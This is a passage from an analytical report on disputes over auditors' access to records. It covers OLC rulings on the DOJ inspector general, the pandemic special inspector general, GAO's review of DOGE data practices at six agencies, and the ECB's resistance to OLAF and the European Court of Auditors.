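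For the records outside the exceptions, OLC had to decide whether the 1978 Act or the secrecy laws prevailed, and it relied on two established rules of interpretation. Under the clear-statement rule, courts do not assume that Congress meant to override strict protections for highly sensitive personal information unless it plainly said so. The Supreme Court took that approach to grand jury secrecy in 1983, when it refused to read an antitrust law as giving state attorneys general access to grand jury files. Under the second rule, a specific law prevails over a general one unless Congress clearly intended otherwise. The secrecy laws state which information they protect, who may receive it and for what purpose, whereas section 6(a)(1) covers every kind of record.

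OLC had used the specificity rule against GAO too. In 1988 it concluded that a law protecting trade secrets at the Food and Drug Administration prevailed over section 716(a), GAO's general right of access. In 2011 it reached the same conclusion about a federal directory of newly hired workers.

OLC then found no clear statement in the 1978 Act. The Act does not mention grand juries, wiretaps or credit records, and it has no phrase such as "notwithstanding any other law". OLC did not consider the word "all" enough, having already held that a law giving the director of central intelligence "all intelligence related to the national security" did not give access to grand jury files.

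The inspector general had a good reply based on the Act's structure. When an inspector general asks a different agency for help, that agency must comply only if no "existing statutory restriction" prevents it. The clause on an inspector general's own agency contains no such limit, which suggests that Congress intended none. OLC called this argument plausible and conceded that it might win in another context, but rejected it here because it relied on an inference and the rule required a clear statement.

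OLC also pointed to a 1978 Senate committee report, which described inspectors general's access as "subject, of course, to the provisions of other statutes, such as the Privacy Act". This is OLC's best historical evidence, but other parts of the report weaken it. The committee explained that the Privacy Act would cause no difficulty, because an exemption for sharing within an agency would leave all the agency's information available to its inspector general. Elsewhere the committee warned that inspectors general must obey the grand jury rule, which it described as prohibiting disclosure "even to Congress". That warning makes most sense if the senators expected inspectors general to have grand jury material.

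The 2015 rider failed for a similar reason. OLC thought "express limitation of section 6(a)" could mean either a limit aimed specifically at inspectors general, as Horowitz's office maintained, or any law that expressly forbids disclosure and so limits section 6(a) in practice. Because both readings were plausible, the rider lacked a clear statement, and OLC chose the reading that preserved the secrecy laws. It added that courts are especially reluctant to read a spending bill as changing permanent law. An official who knowingly violated the rider could have faced criminal penalties, but that threat had little effect once OLC had decided that withholding the records was not a violation.

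OLC's reasoning is legally defensible, since courts use both rules and Congress could have added an override in a few words in 1978. It is less persuasive as an account of what Congress wanted by 2015, because Congress had put the FBI under the inspector general's authority and then passed a rider "designed to improve" access to documents.

### The inspector general's answer and the department's defence

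Horowitz told the Senate Judiciary Committee two weeks later that, for the first time since 1978, executive branch lawyers had concluded that "all" did not mean all. His main objection was that every disclosure would now depend on department employees judging that the inspector general's work qualified, which he said turned independent oversight "on its head". He was also worried about other agencies, because preliminary research had found more than 1,000 laws that restrict disclosure. The Commerce Department's inspector general had already abandoned an audit after agency lawyers, citing guidance they attributed to OLC, said that sharing the records might break another law. Employees might also stop talking to inspectors general if they thought an agency could later accuse them of disclosing information improperly.

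Horowitz also relied on court orders from 1998 and 1999 that treated his office's lawyers as attorneys for the government. The department had sought those orders. Horowitz said two federal judges had issued them. OLC described them as one-page orders from a single judge, with no analysis of the relevant terms, and did not consider itself bound by them.

In its statement to the committee, the U.S. Department of Justice (2015) agreed that the inspector general should have everything needed for oversight, but said that one law required officials to hand over records and they could be punished under others for doing so. It knew of no case in which the inspector general had asked for the three kinds of record and never received them, and these records made up a very small part of what the office requested. Over the previous year the FBI had supplied nearly 400,000 pages and 136,000 emails, and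 almost a dozen people worked on the requests. Three of the four requests that had led to letters to Congress were complete, and the FBI was still processing 1,325 email attachments for the fourth.

The opinion had even loosened the approval rule. A week later, Yates issued new guidance telling officials to give wiretap and credit material to the inspector general when a review qualified, without asking the department's leaders. Grand jury material still needed approval, but an ordinary federal prosecutor could give it. The department argued that this put the inspector general in the same position as the FBI, which also needs a prosecutor's approval to see such material.

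The department and Horowitz were largely describing the same facts but judged access differently. The department considered whether the records eventually arrived, while Horowitz considered how long they took and whose permission he needed. Horowitz had the stronger case on delay, because a review that arrives many months late may no longer be useful to Congress. The evidence that the opinion itself was likely to cause harm is thinner, since OLC left most of the office's work inside the exceptions and the delayed reviews Horowitz listed all predate the opinion.

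Both sides wanted legislation. The council of federal inspectors general, which Horowitz chaired, asked Congress on behalf of 72 offices to exempt inspectors general from any secrecy law that doesn't expressly cover them. The conservative Heritage Foundation's *The Obama Administration's Defiance of Inspectors General* also supported a correction.

### The words that reversed the opinion

Congress first tried another spending rider. Section 540 of the Justice Department's funding law for 2016, enacted in December 2015, barred the department from using the money to deny its inspector general records "under any provision of law". The only exception was a law that explicitly mentions the inspector general and "expressly limits" that office's access.

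This time the Office of Legal Counsel agreed that Congress had been clear, and found only one plausible reading of the rider. *Effect of Appropriations Rider on Access of DOJ Inspector General* (April 2016) advised that the department "may (and must)" disregard the limits in all three secrecy laws when it shared records with the inspector general. The rider expressly addressed conflicts between laws, and by making one exception, for laws that mention inspectors general and limit their access, Congress had implied that there were no others. Two of the secrecy laws do not mention inspectors general, and the wiretap law mentions them without limiting their access, so none of the three fell within the exception.

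OLC also reasoned that any refusal would use some employee's paid time, or at least paper and electricity, so the department could not withhold a record without spending restricted funds. Yates replaced her earlier guidance in May. But a rider expires with its spending law, and her new memorandum applied only while section 540's wording remained in effect.

The *Inspector General Empowerment Act of 2016*, which became law on 16 December 2016, fixed the problem permanently. It rewrote section 6(a)(1) to give inspectors general timely access to all their agency's records "notwithstanding any other provision of law". The only exception is a provision "enacted by Congress" that expressly names the inspector general and "limits the right of access".

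Those words reverse the opinion by changing the default rule. Under OLC's 2015 reading, a detailed secrecy law could block an inspector general's access unless Congress had clearly overridden it. Under the new section, the inspector general gets access unless Congress restricted the office's access by name in the secrecy law. Agency lawyers can therefore disregard nearly all confidentiality laws that never mention inspectors general. The reference to Congress also seems to rule out withholding based on an agency's own regulations or on the common-law privileges that some agencies had invoked.

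Grand jury material has a separate procedure. When an inspector general asks for it, the agency must immediately notify the Attorney General, who has 15 days to decide. The Attorney General must agree unless disclosure would probably:

- interfere with a current criminal investigation or prosecution, or with an undercover operation;
- reveal a confidential source;
- seriously threaten national security;
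- significantly harm American trade or economic interests.

After a refusal, the Attorney General must explain the reason to several congressional committees. The Act exempts requests from the Justice Department's own inspector general from this procedure, leaving that office with the general right of access. Although it lost in 2015, the office now has a stronger claim to grand jury files than inspectors general at other agencies.

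Congress left the Attorney General another way to refuse. Section 8E of the 1978 Act, added in 1988 when the Act was extended to the Justice Department, lets the Attorney General stop an audit to protect matters such as undercover operations, current investigations and national security. The override doesn't apply to this section because it names the inspector general. The 2016 Act also let the Attorney General withhold only the sensitive information instead of halting the whole audit. But the Attorney General has to give the inspector general written reasons, which go to Congress. Horowitz's office had described past uses of this power as infrequent, perhaps partly because an Attorney General who uses it must take responsibility for the refusal.

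The Act also requires inspectors general to describe, in their regular reports to Congress, any incident in which an agency restricted or significantly delayed access, along with the agency's justification. It does not let them publish anything that another law keeps secret.

OLC had in effect interpreted the new section before Congress passed it. An editor's note on the 2015 opinion now quotes the Act and refers readers to the April 2016 analysis of "similar" provisions. Under that analysis, the department must hand over the records. OLC had warned in 2015 that even a "notwithstanding" clause might not override every detailed secrecy law. But both the rider and the Act contain a narrow, explicit exception, which makes that argument much harder to use here.

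### The pandemic inspector general and the Treasury

A later dispute was over the meaning of another phrase, "this Act". In March 2020 Congress passed the CARES Act, which provided more than $2 trillion in pandemic relief and created a Special Inspector General for Pandemic Recovery inside the Treasury. Section 4018 required the new office to audit loans and other investments the Treasury made under programmes established by "this Act", and the Treasury's management of any programme under "this Act". Congress did not say whether the phrase meant the whole CARES Act or only the subtitle containing section 4018, which had its own name, the Coronavirus Economic Stabilization Act. That subtitle provided $500 billion for loans and investments.

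The special inspector general, Brian Miller, took the broader view, which would have given his office two more Treasury programmes: the Payroll Support Program, which helped airlines pay their workers, and the Coronavirus Relief Fund, which went largely to state and local governments. The Congressional Research Service's *Special Inspector General for Pandemic Recovery* had also described the remit as including other Treasury programmes established under the CARES Act. The Treasury's existing inspector general disagreed and made the other-channel claim against Miller's office, asserting sole jurisdiction over both programmes.

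Miller's account is in the Special Inspector General for Pandemic Recovery's *Quarterly Report to the United States Congress* (2021). The Treasury's lawyers gave the office some payroll data in autumn 2020, while denying that the office had jurisdiction, and then discussed giving it direct access to the database. In January 2021 they told Miller that they had not approved direct access. They referred requests for data on the two programmes to the Treasury's inspector general, who would not work with Miller's office and, according to Miller, directed it to "stand down".

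The two inspectors general then looked for someone to settle the dispute. On 31 December the Treasury's inspector general asked the Treasury's lawyers to rule. Miller objected that an agency should not decide who audits its programmes, and went to OLC two weeks later. The Treasury's inspector general wrote to GAO the next day, and afterwards to the inspectors general's council. The council's job under the 2016 Act was to mediate disputes involving more than one inspector general's jurisdiction, but Miller argued that it could not decide whether an office had jurisdiction at all. While OLC considered the dispute, the Treasury answered only general questions about the two programmes and withheld the data.

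The Office of Legal Counsel ruled against Miller on 29 April 2021, though it called the question "close". Its opinion, *Authority of the Special Inspector General for Pandemic Recovery to Oversee Programs* (2021), concluded that "this Act" meant the subtitle. The subtitle had its own title as an Act, funded Miller's office and repeatedly used the phrase "loans, loan guarantees, and other investments", which also describes that office's duties. Senators had added the oversight provisions after Democrats complained that the $500 billion fund had almost no controls.

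Miller's strongest textual point came from section 3 of the CARES Act. The law had two divisions, and under section 3 "this Act" in either one referred "only to the provisions of that division". Miller took that to mean the whole division, which included both disputed programmes, while OLC took it as an outer limit on what "this Act" could cover. OLC compared the section to a rule that "Kansas City area" refers only to places in Kansas, which would leave out the Missouri suburbs but not put all of Kansas in the Kansas City area. OLC acknowledged that earlier opinions, including some of its own, had described "this Act" in similar laws as meaning the division, but said this made sense mainly where a division contained no separately named Acts.

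Miller's office kept oversight of the Treasury's direct loans and its investments in Federal Reserve lending programmes. It had to stop evaluating how states and local governments used the Coronavirus Relief Fund and stop auditing pandemic money for the Postal Service. It also had to close or transfer some criminal investigations and leads. Miller read the ruling as also excluding the Paycheck Protection Program for small businesses from his oversight.

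Horowitz, who by then also chaired the committee coordinating pandemic oversight, said the Treasury's inspector general was already overseeing both disputed programmes and would continue to do so. The argument that another body already provided oversight was therefore stronger here than when the CIA used it against GAO, because the other overseer was an auditor doing the same kind of work. Still, Miller's office had been looking for recipients who took money from several relief programmes at once, and confining it to one group of programmes made that harder.

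### Why Congress repaired one result

OLC is part of the executive branch, so in both disputes the branch being audited decided what an auditor could examine. The conflict of interest was greater in 2015, when OLC ruled on access to its own department's files. In 2021 OLC was at least outside the Treasury, and Miller had chosen it for that reason. He also expected the Justice Department to defend his subpoenas if anyone challenged them, so he needed to know its view. GAO could not take OLC's place, because OLC does not regard the Comptroller General's opinions as binding on the executive branch.

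OLC rejected some of the narrower readings of the secrecy laws that parts of the department had urged in 2015, and it revised its answer within a year, once Congress changed the wording, so neither opinion reads like a simple defence of the agency. But OLC's rulings took effect immediately, and an auditor who lost had to persuade Congress to pass a law.

Miller asked Congress for that, and it does not appear to have acted. Congress had already passed two more relief laws, in December 2020 and March 2021, without adding any programme to the office's remit. The December law also took back the unspent money for the loan programme that the office certainly could audit.

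Several differences probably explain this. The 2015 opinion threatened every inspector general, and together they campaigned for a remedy that the Justice Department said it supported. Miller, by contrast, was in a dispute with another inspector general, and the White House budget office had sided against him. Some potential allies also doubted him. Miller had been a White House lawyer when President Trump nominated him, and Democrats had feared that he would be too weak a watchdog, according to the Star Tribune's *Inspector general for pandemic relief funds warns of oversight breakdown*. By 2021 Democrats controlled both houses. Most importantly, members of Congress could believe that the Treasury's inspector general was covering the two programmes, whereas in the FBI dispute no other inspector general was ready to read the withheld files.

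## The GAO's review of DOGE at six agencies, 2025–2026

In 2025 and 2026, ordinary domestic agencies refused GAO access to records with no evident connection to intelligence. The refusals concerned the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), which President Trump created by executive order on 20 January 2025 to modernise federal technology and make government more efficient. The order told agency heads to give DOGE's central office "full and prompt access" to all their unclassified records, software and IT systems. Members of Congress wanted to know whether the sensitive data in those systems was still safe, but after eighteen months of work GAO could not tell them.

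### What the six agencies supplied

GAO's *DOGE* (2026), published on 29 September, covers the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the Department of Education, the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the Small Business Administration (SBA) and the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA). GAO asked which systems each agency's DOGE team could use, whether the agency had applied its IT security rules to the team, and whether the team had followed them.

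The CFPB, Education, NOAA and the SEC reported that their DOGE teams had access to a total of more than 23 systems for managing contracts, grants, staff and finances. But according to the summary of GAO's *DOGE*, the auditors could not determine whether team members had permission to do things such as view personal information or modify data.

FedScoop's *Agencies largely stonewall GAO on audit of DOGE's data practices* (2026) quotes several of the agencies' reasons for withholding the rest. Bureaucracy Times' *Six Agencies Let DOGE Into the Building* (2026), a wry blog post, adds some details that are less certain because the other accounts lack them.

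| Agency | What it supplied | What GAO asked for and did not get | Reason given | What GAO could not establish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFPB | Levels of access to eight systems; proof that six team members had a privacy briefing and four completed security training | Proof of training for the rest of the team | Litigation or the nature of the information; undue burden | The full extent of access; whether everyone had the training |
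| Education | Confirmation that two of six team members had access; rules of behaviour signed by five | The sixth signed document; details of permissions | Litigation or the nature of the information | Whether anyone had administrative privileges; whether the sixth member accepted the rules |
| NOAA | Partial information on systems | Anything on security controls | GAO had no authority to act for a ranking member | The level of access; whether NOAA applied its security rules |
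| SEC | Proof that two members took awareness training; one background check under way and one from 2017 | The result of the 2017 check; whether a contracts system required more training | Litigation or the nature of the information; only a committee or its chair may ask (Bureaucracy Times) | The level of access; whether both members met the SEC's requirements |
| SBA | Nothing on either subject | All of it | None | Which systems the team could use, and under what controls |
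| VA | Nothing on either subject | All of it | None; it confirmed in June 2026 that it would not explain (Bureaucracy Times) | Which systems the team could use, and under what controls |

Some of these gaps are small and would probably have taken little work to close. Education could have closed one with a single signed form, which GAO requested repeatedly, and the SEC could have closed another by saying whether a background check had ended favourably. The VA's silence is odd for a different reason. Its secretary had said publicly in February 2025 that DOGE representatives were reviewing the department's contracts.

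GAO had better access at two other agencies. At the Treasury's Bureau of the Fiscal Service, it found that the DOGE team had broad access to information in three payment systems. It also found that the bureau had not fully applied its security and privacy controls and that, as a result, a team member had failed to secure some information properly. At the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), GAO checked the logs for the DOGE team's accounts and found no sign-ins during the period it examined. With similar records from the six agencies, GAO might have been able to clear them or identify failures.

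### Whether the minority party may ask

The ranking members (senior minority-party members) of several House and Senate committees requested the DOGE review, along with five other Democrats. NOAA's general counsel told GAO that it had no statutory authority to audit at a ranking member's request. *Agencies withheld records needed to verify DOGE data safeguards, GAO says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that two agencies challenged GAO's authority. Bureaucracy Times identifies the one besides NOAA as the SEC.

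The objection has some basis in law. Section 717 of title 31 requires GAO to evaluate a programme when either house of Congress orders it or a committee with jurisdiction asks, so a request from a ranking member alone does not trigger that requirement. In 2017 the Office of Legal Counsel also concluded that individual members, including ranking members, cannot conduct oversight of the executive branch unless their house or committee delegates that power. The objection reflects a reasonable worry that a minority party could use GAO to run investigations that the majority has declined to authorise.

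But section 717 also lets the Comptroller General evaluate a programme on GAO's own initiative, so a ranking member's letter can prompt an audit that GAO could have started without it. GAO's right of access under section 716(a) depends on what it needs for its work, regardless of who suggested the work. GAO (2025) had already accepted a request about the CFPB from Senator Elizabeth Warren, a ranking member, as "within the scope of its authority". In the September report, it maintained that it had "ample statutory authority" for the DOGE review.

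GAO has the stronger argument. The dispute matters in practice because Republicans held the White House and the committee chairs. If GAO had accepted the objection, an audit requested by Congress would have needed the support of the President's own party.

### Litigation, sensitivity and silence

The CFPB, Education and the SEC cited pending lawsuits or the nature of the information as reasons for withholding it from GAO. According to Bureaucracy Times, Education gave both reasons and did not want to release personal details about DOGE staff without a guarantee of confidentiality. GAO replied that it had routinely obtained this kind of information in earlier cybersecurity audits, including from these agencies, and that it follows the same confidentiality requirements as the agency head. This is a strong answer to the claim that the information is too sensitive to share, because the agencies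 had accepted the same protections before.

A related GAO review at the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) illustrates the litigation argument. HHS handed over many documents but refused to provide screenshots or a routine walk-through that would have corroborated them. It was concerned that information it gave GAO might differ from what it had produced in court, according to a letter from Representative Bobby Scott quoted in *Agencies won't hand over records for an investigation*, a Washington Post story carried by the Daily Herald. Opponents could use such an inconsistency in court, so a government lawyer has good reason to fear it, but an auditor has equally good reason to look for it.

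Section 716 has no exception for records involved in a lawsuit, as GAO told the CFPB in an earlier study, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *GAO issues initial report addressing CFPB reorganization and downsizing efforts* (2026). In a footnote quoted in Reg Report's *GAO stands by report on reorg status of CFPB* (2026), GAO added that the bureau seemed to be including some of the same information in its court filings, which would have made it easy to provide.

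The CFPB also complained that the review placed an "undue burden on its operations". Bureaucracy Times reports that the bureau's lawyers called the audit a "fishing expedition", its chief legal officer accused GAO of harassing the bureau on behalf of a few members of Congress, and the bureau declined a closing meeting to discuss the disagreements. GAO printed the bureau's letters and its own replies in the report.

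The SBA and the VA offered GAO no argument. According to Bureaucracy Times, GAO made requests to the SBA from May 2025 to February 2026 and to the VA from April 2025 to May 2026. Staying silent for that long takes an agency very little effort and avoids committing it to a legal position that a court might reject.

None of the six agencies appears to have made an other-channel claim based on another watchdog's work. At the NLRB, however, GAO deferred to another watchdog. On 14 April 2025, an NLRB employee told Congress that DOGE staff had arrived in March and unlawfully accessed the board's case management systems. The board's inspector general was investigating these allegations, so GAO sensibly limited its own review to the period from 16 April to 25 July to avoid overlap. GAO's reassuring result therefore has no bearing on what the employee alleged.

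### From a demand letter to a lawsuit

If an agency does not answer, GAO can take formal steps under section 716. It can write to the agency's head, then report to the President and Congress, and then sue, waiting 20 days between steps. The letter must state GAO's authority to inspect the records and its reason for wanting them, according to OpenJurist's *31 USC 716*.

GAO could thus have sued about six weeks after sending a formal letter, well within the eighteen months the audit lasted. A letter would also have obliged the heads of the SBA and the VA to give a reason for not complying, though agencies that had ignored requests for months might have ignored the letter too. GAO's summary and the press accounts mention repeated requests but no formal letter.

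GAO's best-known lawsuit gives it reason to be cautious. In 2001 a group chaired by Vice President Dick Cheney drew up a national energy policy. Two ranking House Democrats, Henry Waxman and John Dingell, asked GAO to find out whom the group had met. Cheney refused to provide the records. David Walker, then Comptroller General, went through the formal steps and sued in February 2002.

In *Walker v. Cheney*, decided that December, the federal district court in Washington dismissed the case without ruling on whether GAO was entitled to the records. It held that Walker lacked standing because he had not personally suffered the concrete injury a plaintiff must show before a federal court will hear a case. Any injury was to Congress, and neither house nor any committee had subpoenaed the records or authorised the suit. GAO did not appeal.

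Congress supplied the missing authorisation fourteen years later, in the GAO Access and Oversight Act of 2017. The amended section, reproduced in LegalFix's *§ 716. Availability of information and inspection of records*, authorises the Comptroller General to obtain records "including through the bringing of civil actions". It also requires courts to recognise that authorisation until Congress repeals it, so GAO should not need new approval from whichever party controls Congress when it sues. The Act separately reversed OLC's 2011 conclusion that GAO could not use the federal directory of newly hired workers.

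The Act may not be enough to give GAO standing, because standing is a constitutional requirement that Congress cannot abolish by statute. A judge could accept that Congress had authorised the lawsuit and still find the injury too abstract. But GAO would have a much stronger case for standing than Walker did. No court appears to have tested the new wording.

GAO does not appear to have sued over any of the DOGE refusals. Its officials' comments to reporters describe negotiation but do not explain why it hasn't sued. According to NOTUS's *The Trump Administration Keeps Ghosting Its Congressional Watchdog*, GAO's leaders told staff in May 2026 to consider accommodating reluctant agencies, for example by narrowing requests, and to track missed deadlines so that supervisors or members of Congress could apply pressure. GAO's general counsel, Edda Emmanuelli Perez, said the office was "working them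 through".

This restraint has plausible reasons. If GAO sued and lost on standing again, every agency would know it could refuse without consequence, whereas an untested power to sue still has some deterrent value. GAO has also had only an acting head, Orice Brown, since Gene Dodaro retired as Comptroller General when his term ended.

Russell Vought, the White House budget director, is one of the two officials who can stop a GAO lawsuit by issuing a certificate. He has questioned whether GAO should exist, and in early 2026 he was also acting director of the CFPB. A certificate would be hard to justify here, though, because proof of completed security training is neither an internal deliberation nor a law enforcement record.

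### Publishing what GAO could not see

GAO could only disclose what it had found and what it had been unable to obtain. It usually reports a scope limitation alongside its findings, but here the limitation became the main finding. The report's full title states that Congress and the public "lack assurance" that the agencies protected their systems and data. GAO told Congress roughly how many systems four agencies had opened to DOGE staff, which training records and signatures were missing, and which agencies had not answered. It did not obtain the permissions that would show what DOGE staff could do, and it obtained nothing from the SBA or the VA.

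GAO did not accuse DOGE staff of misusing data at the six agencies, but it also prevented anyone from citing its eighteen-month audit as evidence that nothing had gone wrong. The gaps it identified are specific enough that a committee with subpoena power could turn them almost directly into a list of demands.

The members who had requested the audit could not do that because they were in the minority. Senator Gary Peters, the ranking member of the Senate's homeland security and governmental affairs committee, called the agencies' failure "unacceptable" in a statement to FedScoop. DOGE's temporary central organisation had already closed in July, though its teams at the agencies may have continued.

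In December 2026, GAO reported that the CFPB had not answered questions about how it maintains and analyses data in its consumer complaint system, according to FedScoop's *CFPB dodges GAO questions about data reliability, complaint database* (2026). The bureau's general counsel called it a "non-existent issue". GAO may have asked those questions before it published the DOGE report in September, so this is weak evidence about the report's effect, but it does not suggest that the bureau became more cooperative.

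Disclosure can also leave a cooperative agency looking worse than one that refuses. The Bureau of the Fiscal Service gave auditors access, and GAO publicly described its security failures and made six recommendations, none of which the bureau had implemented by September. The SBA, which told GAO nothing, received a reprimand. An official who knew of serious problems might well prefer the reprimand. A scope limitation puts real pressure on an agency only when someone with power over the agency, such as a committee chair, treats the missing evidence as seriously as a bad finding.

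### How widespread the refusals were

GAO's access problems extended beyond the six agencies. At the May meeting, its leaders described "significant access issues" and named the White House budget office, the housing, commerce and education departments and the SBA as particularly uncooperative. Perez told staff that some agencies had refused requests outright, including agencies that objected to requests from ranking members, and that some were withholding information they had previously provided without difficulty.

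In February 2026 GAO published a study of the CFPB's reorganisation between February and August 2025. The bureau, citing litigation, had refused to meet the auditors or give them the information they requested. GAO relied mainly on court filings, Federal Register notices, press releases and government memoranda, along with some unpublished CFPB documents.

GAO still established that the CFPB had dropped 17 of the 34 enforcement cases under way in January 2025, withdrawn 70 guidance documents and proposed rules, and planned to cut about 88 percent of its staff. Members of Congress had asked about the effect on the bureau's work, which GAO left to a later report. The bureau then criticised the study as inaccurate, biased and incomplete, and confirmed that it would provide no further information.

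GAO had similar trouble when it asked the White House and 25 agencies about DOGE's own staff. NOTUS's *Congress’ Watchdog Is Still Struggling to Get Answers on DOGE* reports that nine agencies sent details on about 60 people, ten sent nothing, and others said they had no DOGE employees. GAO identified nearly 150 more people from public information and court filings, but these sources were less useful than personnel records for checking whether those people had completed ethics training or filed financial disclosures. The White House said its DOGE staff received the usual ethics training but gave GAO no documents to confirm it.

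GAO also met obstruction of this sort before 2025. It said in its annual report for 2024 that the Education Department under President Biden had "regularly delayed" information that GAO had a legal right to, during a review of problems with the federal student aid form. After members of Congress intervened, GAO completed the review and found that errors had led to 432,000 fewer applications. From July 2024 to May 2025, under both administrations, GAO studied a senator's block on military promotions, and none of the 12 generals, admirals and civilian defence leaders it approached would talk to its auditors.

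GAO says it still gets what it needs for most of its work, and in August 2026 a spokeswoman said the "vast majority of agencies" were cooperating. The DOGE and CFPB reviews were politically charged and involved agencies under unusual pressure, so they may give an exaggerated picture of GAO's difficulties. Perez told NOTUS that GAO does not track how many of its audits run into access problems, so the extent of any exaggeration is hard to judge.

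## The European Central Bank against EU investigators and auditors, 1999–2019

In 1999 the European Central Bank (ECB), which sets interest rates for the euro area, shut out the EU's anti-fraud investigators, and it lost the court case that followed. By contrast, no court ruled on whether the CIA, the FBI or the agencies in the DOGE review could lawfully withhold records from their auditors. When the ECB later withheld files on bank supervision from the EU's auditors, the auditors protested for several years and then signed an agreement with it.

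### An in-house investigator instead of OLAF

In 1999 the EU created the European Anti-Fraud Office (OLAF) to investigate fraud, corruption and serious misconduct by EU officials. OLAF belongs to the European Commission, the EU's executive, but its director may not take instructions from the Commission. A regulation of May 1999 gave OLAF "immediate and unannounced access" to any information that EU bodies held. OLAF could copy documents and take custody of any that might disappear. Each body had to adopt a decision setting out how OLAF would work there and requiring its staff to cooperate.

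In October 1999 the ECB adopted a different kind of decision, which made its own Directorate for Internal Audit responsible for investigating fraud. An anti-fraud committee of three outsiders, whom the ECB's Governing Council would appoint, would oversee the directorate's work. Staff had to report fraud to the directorate or the committee. The decision left out OLAF's powers, and its only link to OLAF was that the committee would handle relations with the panel that monitors OLAF.

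The Commission, which today also enforces the EU's rules for AI developers, asked the Court of Justice in January 2000 to annul the decision, in *Commission v ECB* (C-11/00). The European Parliament, the Council of member-state governments and the Netherlands supported the Commission. According to the *Judgment of the Court of 10 July 2003*, the ECB argued that the OLAF regulation did not apply to it and was unlawful if it did.

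Two of the ECB's objections were technical. The treaty let the EU legislate against fraud affecting the Community's "financial interests", which the ECB took to mean the general EU budget, from which it receives nothing. The judges replied that the phrase covered more than the budget, including the money of a bank that the treaty itself had created. The ECB also complained that nobody had consulted it on the regulation, but its right to be consulted covered only its own fields of competence, which did not include fraud prevention.

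### Independence, other controls and secrecy

The ECB's more serious argument concerned its independence. The treaty forbids EU institutions and governments from trying to influence the people who run the ECB. The bank argued that the mere threat of an OLAF investigation could put pressure on them. It conceded that the likelihood of this was "extremely small", but said that financial markets might lose confidence if the Commission even appeared able to influence the bank.

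The Court of Justice held that the treaty protects the ECB from political pressure while it carries out its tasks, but does not exempt it from EU law in general. The bank had not shown how a fraud investigation would interfere with those tasks. OLAF's director needed sufficiently serious suspicions to open an investigation, and inspectors had to carry a written authority stating the investigation's subject. The regulation was not unlawful even if some traders misunderstood these safeguards.

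The ECB also argued that it was already subject to checks by external auditors, the European Court of Auditors (which audits EU institutions and, despite its name, hears no cases), its internal audit directorate and the new committee. The judges answered that examining accounts or efficiency is different work from investigating a suspected fraud. They also held that the EU legislature was entitled to prefer one independent, specialised investigator to internal controls that each institution designed for itself. The test favoured the legislature, since the judges would overrule its choice only if it was manifestly inappropriate, and they upheld that choice without finding that the ECB's own controls were bad.

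Finally, the ECB argued that it needed to protect interest-rate decisions, plans to influence exchange rates and the technical details of banknotes, and that it would have to exclude so much that OLAF would have little left to investigate. The court agreed that some information was sensitive, but said the ECB could protect it in its decision on how OLAF would work there, as long as it showed that each restriction was necessary. OLAF's staff also had a duty of professional secrecy.

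Putting the burden of proof on the ECB made a great difference. In Luxembourg the starting point was a general right of access, and the body that wanted an exception had to justify it. In the FBI dispute, the Office of Legal Counsel had put the burden on the inspector general.

The ECB argued that its decision only strengthened its internal controls and could coexist with OLAF's powers. The judges read the decision together with its preamble, concluded that the ECB had tried to give its directorate a monopoly, and annulled the decision on 10 July 2003. According to a press summary from the Court of Justice, they also annulled a decision by the European Investment Bank, the EU's lending arm, that had kept OLAF out in the same way. Eleven months later, the European Central Bank (2004) adopted terms for OLAF investigations and amended its staff rules.

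So the ECB still wrote the terms on which investigators would enter, much as the American intelligence director writes the rule on GAO's access. In the ECB's case, however, a court had said what the bank would have to prove, and could annul its terms if they went too far.

### What "operational efficiency" covers

In defending itself against OLAF, the ECB had cited the Court of Auditors as one of the outside bodies that already kept it in check. But under Article 27.2 of the ECB's statute, the treaty provisions on the Court of Auditors' audits apply only to an examination of the "operational efficiency of the management of the ECB". A private audit firm checks the accounts. The statute does not define operational efficiency, and the judges in the OLAF case did not need to.

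The clause became much more important in November 2014, when the ECB took over supervision of the euro area's largest banks from national authorities. By 2016 it directly supervised 129 banking groups with more than €21 trillion in assets. The regulation that gave the ECB this role repeated the old audit clause, so wording drafted for a central bank also set the limits on audits of a supervisor that can withdraw a bank's licence.

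The European Court of Auditors' first report on the new system, *Single Supervisory Mechanism* (2016), lists what the auditors asked for and did not get.

| Subject | What the ECB withheld | What the auditors could not assess |
|---|---|---|
| The 2014 health check of banks | Guidelines on valuing collateral and the process for selecting risky assets, among other papers | How efficiently the ECB had managed the exercise |
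| Decisions of the Supervisory Board, which plans supervision | Minutes, decisions and the papers behind them | Whether delays came from poor procedure or difficult cases |
| Supervision from the office | Most of a 346-page manual, the risk-scoring models and the files on sampled banks | Whether the ECB used the data it demanded from banks |
| Inspections at banks | Inspection reports and annexes on method, reportedly 1,000 pages long | Any stage of an inspection, from choosing the bank to checking the report |
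| Reporting to the European Parliament | The record of board proceedings that a parliamentary committee receives | Whether the reporting was complete |

The last refusal is the hardest to defend, because the ECB was already giving that record to politicians and so cannot have objected to all outside readers.

The auditors still learned much from interviews, staffing data and procedural documents. ECB staff had led only 12 percent of inspections, though the law assigned inspections to the ECB. The internal audit directorate, which the ECB had presented as an adequate safeguard in the OLAF case, had spent 15 percent of its recorded time on bank supervision in 2015. The ECB replied that the team for this work was still growing that year.

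The ECB made a carve-out argument about access. It said that it had supplied everything within the auditors' mandate, and that minutes and individual supervisory decisions did not concern the operational efficiency of its management. It denied any lack of cooperation and described the dispute as "a different interpretation of the remit of the audit". Separately, it cited professional secrecy as the reason its board's proceedings were confidential.

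The ECB's reading has some merit, because Article 27.2 plainly gives the auditors less than a full audit mandate, and an official who reads hundreds of files on individual banks may well start to second-guess the supervisor. But the clause limits the subject of an audit and does not list documents the auditors may not see. They wanted to know whether the ECB's procedures caused delays, which is a question about efficiency, and the ECB gave them only tables of dates. The auditors needed the papers behind each decision to tell whether it took a long time because the procedure was slow or because the bank was complicated.

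The United States and Canada give their national auditors much more access to bank supervisors. GAO has full rights to audit American bank supervisors, according to the European Court of Auditors, and its audits generally include a sample of decisions on individual banks. GAO, which could not get access to the CIA, could therefore see the kind of bank files that the ECB was withholding. Canada's national auditor also has full rights over its bank supervisor, and neither office reported any barrier to information.

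### More documents, but not the files

The ECB was more forthcoming in the next audit, which covered how it identifies and deals with banks in financial trouble. By its own count, it provided 509 documents, about 5,800 pages, and took part in 38 meetings. The European Court of Auditors' *The operational efficiency of the ECB’s crisis management for banks* (2018) nevertheless describes its findings as provisional.

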